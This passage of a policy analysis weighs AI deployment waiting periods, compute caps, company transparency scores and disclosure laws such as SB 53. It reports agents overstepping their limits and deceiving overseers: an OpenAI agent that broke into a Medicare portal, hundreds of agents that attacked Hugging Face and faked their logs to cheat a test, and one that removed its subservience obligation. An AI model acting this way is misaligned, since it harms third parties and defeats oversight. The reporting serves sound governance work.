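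The effect of Patel's rule is harder to estimate because it depends on how long each launch takes. Lifland estimates that waiting would delay research automation by two thirds of the wait to all of it. If that held for a 195-day wait, research automation would arrive four to six months late, though Lifland made the estimate for much shorter waits.

### Whether the public and the laboratory face the same danger

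Patel supports his comparison between the public and the laboratory mainly with the example of monitoring. He argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone to make a bioweapon, nobody should rely on them to notice a swarm of agents inside the data centre poisoning the next model's training data or leaving holes in its test environments. He considers the second failure strictly worse, because the next model will be able to do everything the current one can and more.

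How many harmful attempts succeed depends on how many are made as well as how good the monitor is. Suppose a monitor misses one harmful attempt in a thousand. If members of the public make 50,000 attempts to get help with a weapon, about 50 succeed. A few thousand employees might make none, so a monitor that is inadequate for public release could be good enough for internal use. The comparison reverses if the model itself makes the attempts. Thousands of copies may be running inside the company day and night, careful hiring does nothing to stop them, and one success could be enough if it plants a flaw that later models inherit.

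The monitors also look for different things. A public model's classifiers have to distinguish medical research from weapons research, and Anthropic's classifiers struggled to do so. Supervising programming agents never requires that distinction, so failing at it is weak evidence that the company would miss sabotage.

Patel suggests that public models might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors can't use them to catch up while the American developer waits. This precaution is sensible, but it weakens his test, because 90 days of public use would then produce almost no evidence about how the model does AI research, which is the work the rule is supposed to clear it for. Customers would still find general faults, such as cheating on programming tasks, and a model that cheats on those will probably cheat on experiments too. To learn more, a developer would have to let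 some vetted outsiders use the version without the refusals.

His other reasons for the rule don't depend on this argument. If he is right that release alerts governments and keeps one company from secretly pulling ahead, release would do both even for a model that was safe inside the company.

### Weaker siblings and small updates

Patel would let a company satisfy the rule by releasing a version of the model with safeguards. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if it had also released Fable. That pairing is reasonable because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are configurations of one model. Another developer might set a price for the public version that nobody would pay. It might also try to satisfy the rule with a much smaller model trained on the large one's answers, or with the same model given far less computing time for each question. A law would therefore need some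 measure of how similar the two versions are. For example, it could require the public version to score within two points of the internal one on a general capabilities index, leaving out the subjects that its safeguards block.

Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" could also let developers avoid the wait by making small updates. Anthropic's recent models improved by 29 index points a year, by dprkay's reading. At that pace, if a regulator counted five points as significant, a developer that compared each model only with the one before could add two points every 25 days and never have to wait. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait. The third update would then be six points ahead and would trigger the rule.

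The Californian bill, SB 27, is stricter about updates. It counts the waiting period from the developer's last change to the model's weights, so even a little further training produces a version that must wait. But the bill exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Lifland and colleagues think training methods are already improving so fast that a new model below that threshold can probably outperform the older, larger models that would be available under a wait of several months. They want the exemption removed or revised.

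They also worry about outsourcing. Under SB 27, a startup can use a large developer's newest model for AI research without any wait, and the results may reach the developer. Patel's rule would have the same problem unless public models refused to do AI research, because every customer would have the model for 90 days before its developer could use it for research.

### Pressure to release early

In the table, a developer that cuts its launch preparations from 15 weeks to four can begin research 11 weeks sooner under Brinton's or Patel's rule, but no sooner under Amodei's. Patel wants companies to take their time over safeguards, but his rule delays their research by a week for every week they spend on safeguards. This is a serious defect as long as companies judge their own safeguards.

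Combining the two kinds of rule would remove much of the pressure. If *T* is the day training ends and *R* the day of release, a law could set

first day of research = the later of *T* + 195 days and *R* + 90 days.

A developer that finished training on 1 February could then release the model at any time up to 17 May and still start research on 15 August. More work on safeguards would delay the research only if it pushed the release past 17 May. The developer would have to wait at least 195 days to start research, even if the model was ready for public release on the day training finished.

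A law would also have to specify whether the 90-day period continues when a model goes offline, as Fable 5 did in June. If it did, a company could launch a model, withdraw it at the first complaint and still get permission for internal use when the period ended. If the period paused, a government that suspended a model would also halt the developer's research with it, which might make officials slower to act.

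### Rivals outside the rule

Patel wants the rule to bind the whole AI industry, but an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. If a launch were slow, Patel's rule would leave American researchers using models at least 195 days old. If the American lead were six months, the newest Chinese models would be about as good as the ones those researchers were using.

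The AI Futures Project responds to such worries by arguing that slowing the American industry would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less worth stealing. This argument supports a simple waiting period more strongly than Patel's version, because compulsory release would put the newest American model on sale, and competitors could train on its answers even if it refused to do AI research for them.

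*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's main advantage over China is its computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and as models improve, this lets it run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If American companies had to wait to use new models, they could still run older ones on all those machines. Parrack notes that the advantage could fail if China pools its computing power while American companies divide theirs, or if export controls on chips break down. The case for a long wait is weaker if either seems likely.

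### Caps on research computing

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap that would let a company use at most 15% of its computing power to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of very rapid self-improvement by about a year. In their illustration, a company without a cap uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. Under a cap, it could move the computing power above the limit to serving customers and to safety research.

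Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers a reason to expect caps to work well. METR attributed 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power to test their ideas, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. The calculation uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt:

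speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

The formula allows a rough comparison between capping research computing and imposing a waiting period. Cutting research computing from 64% of the total to 15% would leave 23% of the original amount. If the amount of labour stayed the same, progress would fall to about 52% of its former speed. But AI agents also run on the capped machines, and if they did all the labour, it would shrink in proportion and progress would fall to 23%. A waiting period wouldn't reduce computing, but it would make the AI labour less effective. If working with an older model halved the effective labour, progress would fall to 68%. The halving is only an example, and a longer wait would slow progress more.

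The cap also gives up more of America's advantage in chips. If Chinese companies put 64% of their computing into research and American companies put in 15%, a ninefold lead in total computing would shrink to about a twofold lead in research computing.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as deployment lags, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has longer-lasting effects. They were responding to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who prefers to block internal deployment. They think the choice is close enough that campaigners should back whichever policy is more likely to pass.

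A cap avoids disputes about siblings, updates and release dates, and gives nobody a reason to launch early. However, it requires regulators to separate capabilities research from other work, which Larsen and Dean admit is hard to define. Their definition would include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could run a forbidden model on unmonitored machines, so inspectors would need a full account of its computing under either a cap or a wait.

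The two measures also deal with different dangers. Under a cap alone, a deceptive model could use 15% of the company's machines to start work on its successor the day the model was finished. A wait would delay that and give people time to discover the deception first.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether computing for safety has to come out of capabilities research. In Gan's economic model, a company can take it from customers instead. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, doing this early lowers it to 51%. The best tested rule that also cuts capabilities research comes within one percentage point of that. The result depends on how readily extra computing turns into safety knowledge. If safety research is limited by years of human thought, as the AI Futures Project suspects, taking computing from customers would achieve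 less and slowing research would be more useful.

SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December, combines a cap with a wait. Both measures would take effect on 1 April 2027, but the bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the number of days. During the wait a developer may sell access to the new model, but neither measure requires it to, so a company could obey both and still keep its strongest model to itself.

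## Why critics call the developers' governance opaque

Caps and waiting periods work only if someone outside a company knows how it uses its computers and when it finished training a model. Outsiders now learn this mostly when a company chooses to tell them. Critics who call the companies opaque may mean that the public lacks facts about the models, about how executives decide to use and release them, or about what the models have done wrong. These complaints need separate answers, because a company can publish hundreds of pages about a model without mentioning who argued against releasing it.

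### How the transparency index scores a company

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) provides the most systematic evidence about what companies reveal. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots. The researchers asked 100 yes-or-no questions about the flagship models of 13 companies and gave one point for each adequate disclosure. Thirty-four questions covered what went into the model, such as data, computing and money, 30 covered the model and its release, and 36 covered what happened once people were using it.

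Two researchers scored each answer independently, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgments, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their provisional scores and could correct them or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how willing its staff are to respond to the researchers.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. This range is less informative than it looks, partly because IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million and so had much less to protect than a company spending billions. Every question also carries the same weight, so a company gets as much credit for reporting the water it used in training as for stating what level of risk would stop a release. The table therefore shows six companies' totals and the share of points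 each earned in the areas most relevant to this dispute.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total out of 100 | 46 | 35 | 41 | 31 | 14 | 95 |
| Acquiring data | 25% | 8% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| Computing | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 11% | 100% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
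| Release | 75% | 63% | 88% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Monitoring after release | 57% | 71% | 43% | 29% | 0% | 100% |

Anthropic and OpenAI did comparatively well on risk. They, IBM and AI21 Labs were the only companies that tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. But Anthropic and OpenAI both scored zero on computing. One computing question was how a company divides its machines among its teams, which a regulator would need to know to enforce a cap on research.

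Outsiders also had trouble checking what the companies did publish. Only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions in its capability tests, so readers could not tell how much of a high score came from memorized answers.

### Why the average fell from 58 to 40

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, and the researchers announced the result under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). They also warned that the criteria had changed. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine stayed the same. Many became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for saying that its model could generate text, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

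The set of companies changed too, and the published scores show how much that mattered. The nine companies that appear in both years averaged 55.3 in 2024 and 49.2 in 2025. Five others left after 2024, having averaged 62.6. The four newcomers were DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney (14 each). The fall of 17.2 points therefore breaks down as

17.2 = 2.6 (companies leaving) + 6.1 (the same nine scoring lower) + 8.5 (companies joining).

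Nearly two thirds of the fall came from scoring different companies. However, the nine companies include IBM and Writer, a smaller business-software firm, and both improved a great deal. The average score for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI fell from 49.6 to 38.4. Stricter questions must explain some of that drop, but how much is unclear from the totals.

Some changes in disclosure don't depend on how the questions were worded. AI21 Labs published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report on their own practices, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped, so the researchers had to search its public documents, which alone could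 account for its five-point drop.

Some companies that declined explained why. One did not consider itself an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for a company selling to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. The second excuse is weak because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Companies have better reasons for secrecy, including lawsuits over training data and the risk of helping competitors.

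The scores describe models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4. Anthropic and OpenAI have since voluntarily disclosed much more, including Anthropic's system card for a model it was withholding and both companies' pretraining loss curves. These disclosures are substantial, but a long document can still mislead readers. For example, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's research was accelerating.

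The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, runs an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies on their safety practices and openness. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade of the eight companies assessed, a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to control AI much more capable than today's. The institute campaigns against the race to build such systems, so readers may want to discount its grades a little. The experts also worked mainly from public documents and the companies' survey answers, so a company with good but secret plans would have received a bad grade.

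### Safety documents that came late

Two releases in the spring of 2025 did much to establish the companies' reputation for opacity. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the results of its safety tests, and in the meantime people outside the company could not tell whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* points out that Google had promised the Biden White House a report on every significant new public release. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without any system card.

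Google replied that the first version was experimental and that it would publish a card at general release. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need its own card. That argument has some merit, because OpenAI already sold stronger models. The weakness in both replies is that the company decides which releases need a card. Anyone could use the experimental Gemini, so calling it experimental did not reduce the risk.

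Both companies have since published more promptly. OpenAI released a system card with GPT-5 on launch day in August 2025, and Google did the same for Gemini 3 Pro that November. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has also required developers to publish a report no later than the launch of a new frontier model. But critics had complaints besides lateness. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who read OpenAI's published biological tests of an earlier model, o1-preview, and could not tell whether the model met the company's definition of high risk. The analyst suspected that OpenAI could not tell either. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded a policy institute, complained that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

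### How a company approves a release

Companies do publish their procedures in outline. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangers and recommends what to do, and the chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide. Google told Wan and colleagues that it may test a model internally, then give trusted testers access, and then release it to a small share of its users. Seven of the 13 companies in the index described such stages, and seven disclosed the levels of risk that would change a decision.

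Outsiders can often find out who decides and by what general standard, but it is much harder to find out how a particular decision was made. System cards sometimes report what an internal committee concluded, but they seldom mention who disagreed or how executives responded. The public learned of expert testers' unease about the flattering GPT-4o update only because the release went wrong and OpenAI explained itself afterwards. If the update had caused no scandal, the testers' doubts would probably have stayed inside the company.

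A decent argument for some of this privacy is that staff may speak more frankly in meetings, and be more willing to put their doubts in writing, if they don't expect their words to be published. That is a reason not to publish minutes, but a company could still report that three of its seven reviewers opposed a launch, and why, without naming them.

### What former employees could say

When companies don't make internal dissent public, people who leave are one of the few sources of information about it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left that spring.

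Altman answered that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents containing such terms and his signature. OpenAI removed the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included a promise not to disparage the company, and said it would not enforce them.

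These agreements were an unusually harmful kind of secrecy because they barred former employees from revealing that the agreements existed. Someone who noticed that former employees rarely criticised OpenAI might have concluded that they had few complaints.

Conditions for employees who raise concerns have improved. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later in 2024, and SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Jacob Coxon could criticise both companies under his own name when he left Anthropic. Still, Mills's sources stayed anonymous, perhaps to protect their careers.

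### The leaked bill

Critics also want to know what the companies ask of lawmakers in private. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, as summarised in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

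Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill two members of Congress introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators and override many of the same state laws. But under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected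 that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving it alone. Hashim did like some provisions, including those on company security and automated AI research.

In reply, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his explanation that policymakers had asked what the company's public proposals would look like as a bill, so Anthropic had shared a draft with a small number of congressional offices. Cimino said the draft left out the ideas in Amodei's September essay on pacing because the company was still working out how, or whether, to turn them into law. Mowshowitz accepted that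 a draft bill need not contain everything its sponsor wants, but thought this one was a very bad starting point for negotiation.

Cimino's account is plausible, and companies, unions and charities all send draft bills to legislators in private. Anthropic had published the underlying proposals months earlier, so it had not hidden its general position. But the leak revealed details that mattered. Anyone who had read only Amodei's essay would have expected the company to want a government that could slow AI down, whereas the draft would have made slowing it down difficult.

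Hashim thinks the draft came from a company that wanted protection after a capricious government had mistreated it. Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after the unexplained order that took Fable 5 offline in June, but that did not mean the judge should weigh only one side's losses. A month after the leak, Amodei's second essay asked for much stronger government powers.

### Karpf's objection to self-regulation

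Dave Karpf had predicted something like this in September, before the leak, when he argued that Amodei's proposals for pacing all benefited Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to the company's commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

Karpf's most detailed criticism is of embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. Evaluators at Anthropic would have neither advantage, he argued, and would work beside employees whose pay starts at around $400,000. Evaluators who earned much less would eventually apply for jobs at the company, and the money to match that pay would have to come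 from people invested in its success. He compared the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

Karpf is right about the incentives, and the leaked bill partly supports him, because it would let evaluators certify themselves and take money from the developer. So far, though, METR has not behaved like a captured auditor. It has publicly criticised Anthropic's reports, which evaluators hoping for a job there would be unlikely to do. The more lasting problem is that Anthropic invited the evaluators in and could ask them to leave.

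Karpf also wrote that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. That was a fair reading of parts of the September essay, which relied heavily on commitments among companies, but it doesn't fit Amodei's November proposals for legislation well. Still, a company can sincerely want regulation and try to choose the regulations, so Karpf's advice to keep the industry from designing its own oversight applies to the later proposals too. He would start with existing powers, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who said the agency could do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

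### The Medicare breach

The complaint about incidents is easier to test because dates are hard to dispute. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia when it got into parts of a Medicare statistics service that the government says were not public. It did this without a password, by making the server run instructions sent through a public reporting page. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reports in the Guardian and TechCrunch, describes what happened next.

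| Date (2026) | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets in | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers the breach while reviewing old activity | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia notifies the national cyber agency | 89 |
| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details | 96 |

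The email was five paragraphs long. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met Altman earlier that month and said Altman did not mention the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

The damage appears to have been small. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that the portal existed to provide health statistics to the public, and that neither side had found evidence that personal records were accessed. OpenAI described what the agent reached as aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese said the agent had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September.

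OpenAI explained the 26 days or so between discovery and the email by saying it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Under a rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have heard about three weeks earlier. But OpenAI had already taken about eight weeks to notice the breach, roughly twice as long as it took to report it, and it noticed only because the attack on Hugging Face in July had prompted a review. No disclosure rule can make a company report something it has not detected. During those eight weeks OpenAI knew no more about the breach than the public did, which is arguably more alarming than a decision to keep quiet.

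The Australian government was also slow. Services Australia waited 11 days after reading the email before asking OpenAI for details. A notice to a proper security contact, along with a phone call, might have shortened the wait considerably.

### OpenAI's 19 published cases

In mid-September, a week before the Medicare breach became public, OpenAI released six reports of agents behaving in unexpected or worrying ways. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as the first under a new disclosure framework. In one, an agent had removed an "obligation to be subservient". OpenAI also introduced an internal process for staff to report safety problems and planned to track misalignment regularly, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

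By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) covers the latest four, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", yet it did not discover or disclose them until months later.

These reports are OpenAI's best answer to the charge that it hides its failures. No law required it to publish most of them, and several are embarrassing. A company that publishes 19 incidents also unfairly looks worse than one that publishes none. Critics who treat every disclosure as an admission of wrongdoing give other companies a reason not to disclose their own incidents.

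The reports can't show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI's agents carry out an enormous number of tasks, and the 19 cases might be nearly all of the serious ones or a small fraction. OpenAI finds the incidents, rates their severity and chooses which to describe, so the count could rise because agents are behaving worse or because staff are looking harder. The cases cluster in May and June, probably for both reasons, since the review that found the Medicare breach looked back at that period.

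## What developers would have to disclose

OpenAI decided which 19 incidents to publish. A legal duty to disclose would take that decision away from the company. How much outsiders gained would depend on which facts the duty covered, how soon they were due and who could read them.

Five kinds of document would cover most of what critics ask about. Companies already produce some version of each, and state law now requires parts of them. The table gives any deadlines California has set.

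| Document | What it contains | When it is due | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The dangers a company tests for, the results that call for safeguards, and who decides | Review every year; publication within 30 days of a material change | The public |
| System card | One model's capabilities, tests and safeguards | By the day of release | The public |
| Risk report | The dangers from all the company's models, released or not | When the company chooses | The public, often with redactions |
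| Incident report | What happened, when, and whether internal use was involved | Within 15 days of discovery | Officials |
| Internal deployment report | What models do inside the company and how people supervise them | Every three months, for a summary of the risks only | Officials |

A safety framework contains the rules a company intends to follow with every model. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively within the company, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft.

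METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists another element that SB 53 does not require: conditions for halting development when a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready. A promise to halt has some legal force in California, since the state can fine a large developer for not following its own framework. But the developer can rewrite the framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. It could therefore drop the promise and start the work it had ruled out before telling the public.

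The rule also encourages vagueness, because a company that promises little is unlikely to break its promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, because legislators increasingly rely on these documents to hold companies to account and it was unclear what each one committed its company to do. An early accusation under SB 53 was about what a framework required. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have added the safeguards against deception and sabotage that the framework required at that level. A court would have to interpret OpenAI's own rules to settle the matter.

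SB 53 requires a transparency report, or a system card in its place, for each new model. Smaller developers only have to give basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The requirement applies once a company makes a model available for a third party to use, so it appears to cover limited releases such as Project Glasswing. It does not cover models used only by the company's own staff.

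### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will follow on 1 January 2027. Amendments signed in March brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

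Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | The act's duties since August 2025; power to fine due from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model is available in New York | Signatories; the safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
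| Public | Framework; report on each newly released model | The same, plus a list of large developers that have registered | Shortened framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Officials only | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | The same, plus details of ownership and contacts | Full framework and model report; incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
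| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones | Under the act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The main difference between California and Europe, which DWT (2025) noted when SB 53 passed, is that California makes companies publish material that in Europe goes directly to regulators. European officials should therefore learn more than the Californian public, and the European public may learn most from the documents published in California.

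The penalties differ far more than the disclosure requirements. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The California Assembly's analysis of the final version of SB 53 lists several amendments that weakened the bill. Late in its passage, legislators cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and required companies to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of internal models instead of publishing the assessments.

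New York gives its regulator more power than California does. Under the RAISE Act, the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, while the California office that receives reports has no general power to do so. Large developers must also register before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and pay a share of the supervising office's costs. Both states expect a summary of internal risks every three months. Under California's law, a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" as long as it tells the state, but in New York the developer and the regulator must agree on the change.

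These state laws may not last. DWT considers both prime targets of President Trump's executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Anthropic's leaked draft would also have overridden some state laws. In his November essay, however, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal bill in most areas, and that the bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the same few measures recur in American and foreign rules, including a published safety framework and a risk assessment. A federal law would probably contain those measures whatever happened to the state laws.

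### What counts as an incident

California and New York use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", and it is narrow. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophe happens, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
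- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would therefore not have to report it to either state unless people were hurt or another clause applied. This is a strange gap, since the same laws require developers to explain how they protect those weights.

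The definition did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a hidden message board, some 700 joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. On 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of them triggered the law.

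Nobody was hurt, so only the clause on deception could have applied. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and, Fortune (2026) reported, were looking for information that would help them cheat on it. But SB 53 excludes deception during a test only if the test was designed to provoke deception, and a test of hacking skill doesn't obviously qualify. An official could reasonably have decided that faking logs and breaking into another company showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The developer makes this judgment first, and a company that reads the clause narrowly does not have to tell anyone that the question came up.

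The breach of the Australian Medicare portal would also fall outside the definition, so New York's 72-hour limit would not have shortened the 84 days that Australia waited. If the limit had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to New York's financial regulator.

A better test would be whether a model entered a computer system without permission, whatever the damage. Staff could answer that within hours, without estimating the risk of catastrophe. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is a fair objection, and this test would bring in many trivial cases, such as an agent opening a page that the page's owner forgot to lock. But a short confidential notice takes little work, and officials need reports of minor incidents to spot a pattern in them.

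Opinion has moved that way since the summer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be strengthened. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, a tougher bill he vetoed in 2024 (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treat SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and they want California to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. (People who worked on or advised their report have since gone to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports.)

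### Fifteen questions about internal models

California calls for a summary of the risks from internal use, and the EU code calls for a description of how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including for building and testing other models. Neither gives much more detail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions to draw out that detail, grouped under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

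They count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged" tasks that shape the company's research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can also use it. Earlier definitions covered only models that outsiders could not use. The wider definition matters for cases like Claude Haiku 4.5, a public model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police while inventing example tasks for Anthropic.

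On capabilities, Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how each internal model is related to their public models, because a model adapted from a public one has probably had similar safety training. They also ask for scores on tests of research and programming skill, and for a broad description of where internal models outperform public ones, such as in hacking. Finally, they ask what share of a company's internal computing goes to running internal models, since a sudden rise could mean that the company is automating its research.

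The questions on usage are the most revealing. Developers would have to report how long their models work without human direction, whether seconds, minutes, hours or days. They would also have to report what proportion of changes to the training pipeline (the software and data that produce the next model) a human expert reviews, and how. If experts review only one change in ten, a scheming model mostly has to fool other software rather than a person.

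For safety mitigations, a company would describe its monitoring and other safeguards, explain how it had tried to defeat them, and give the models' scores on misalignment tests. The governance questions cover forbidden uses, rules for staff, the behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond, how often it reviews all this, and roughly how many people have access.

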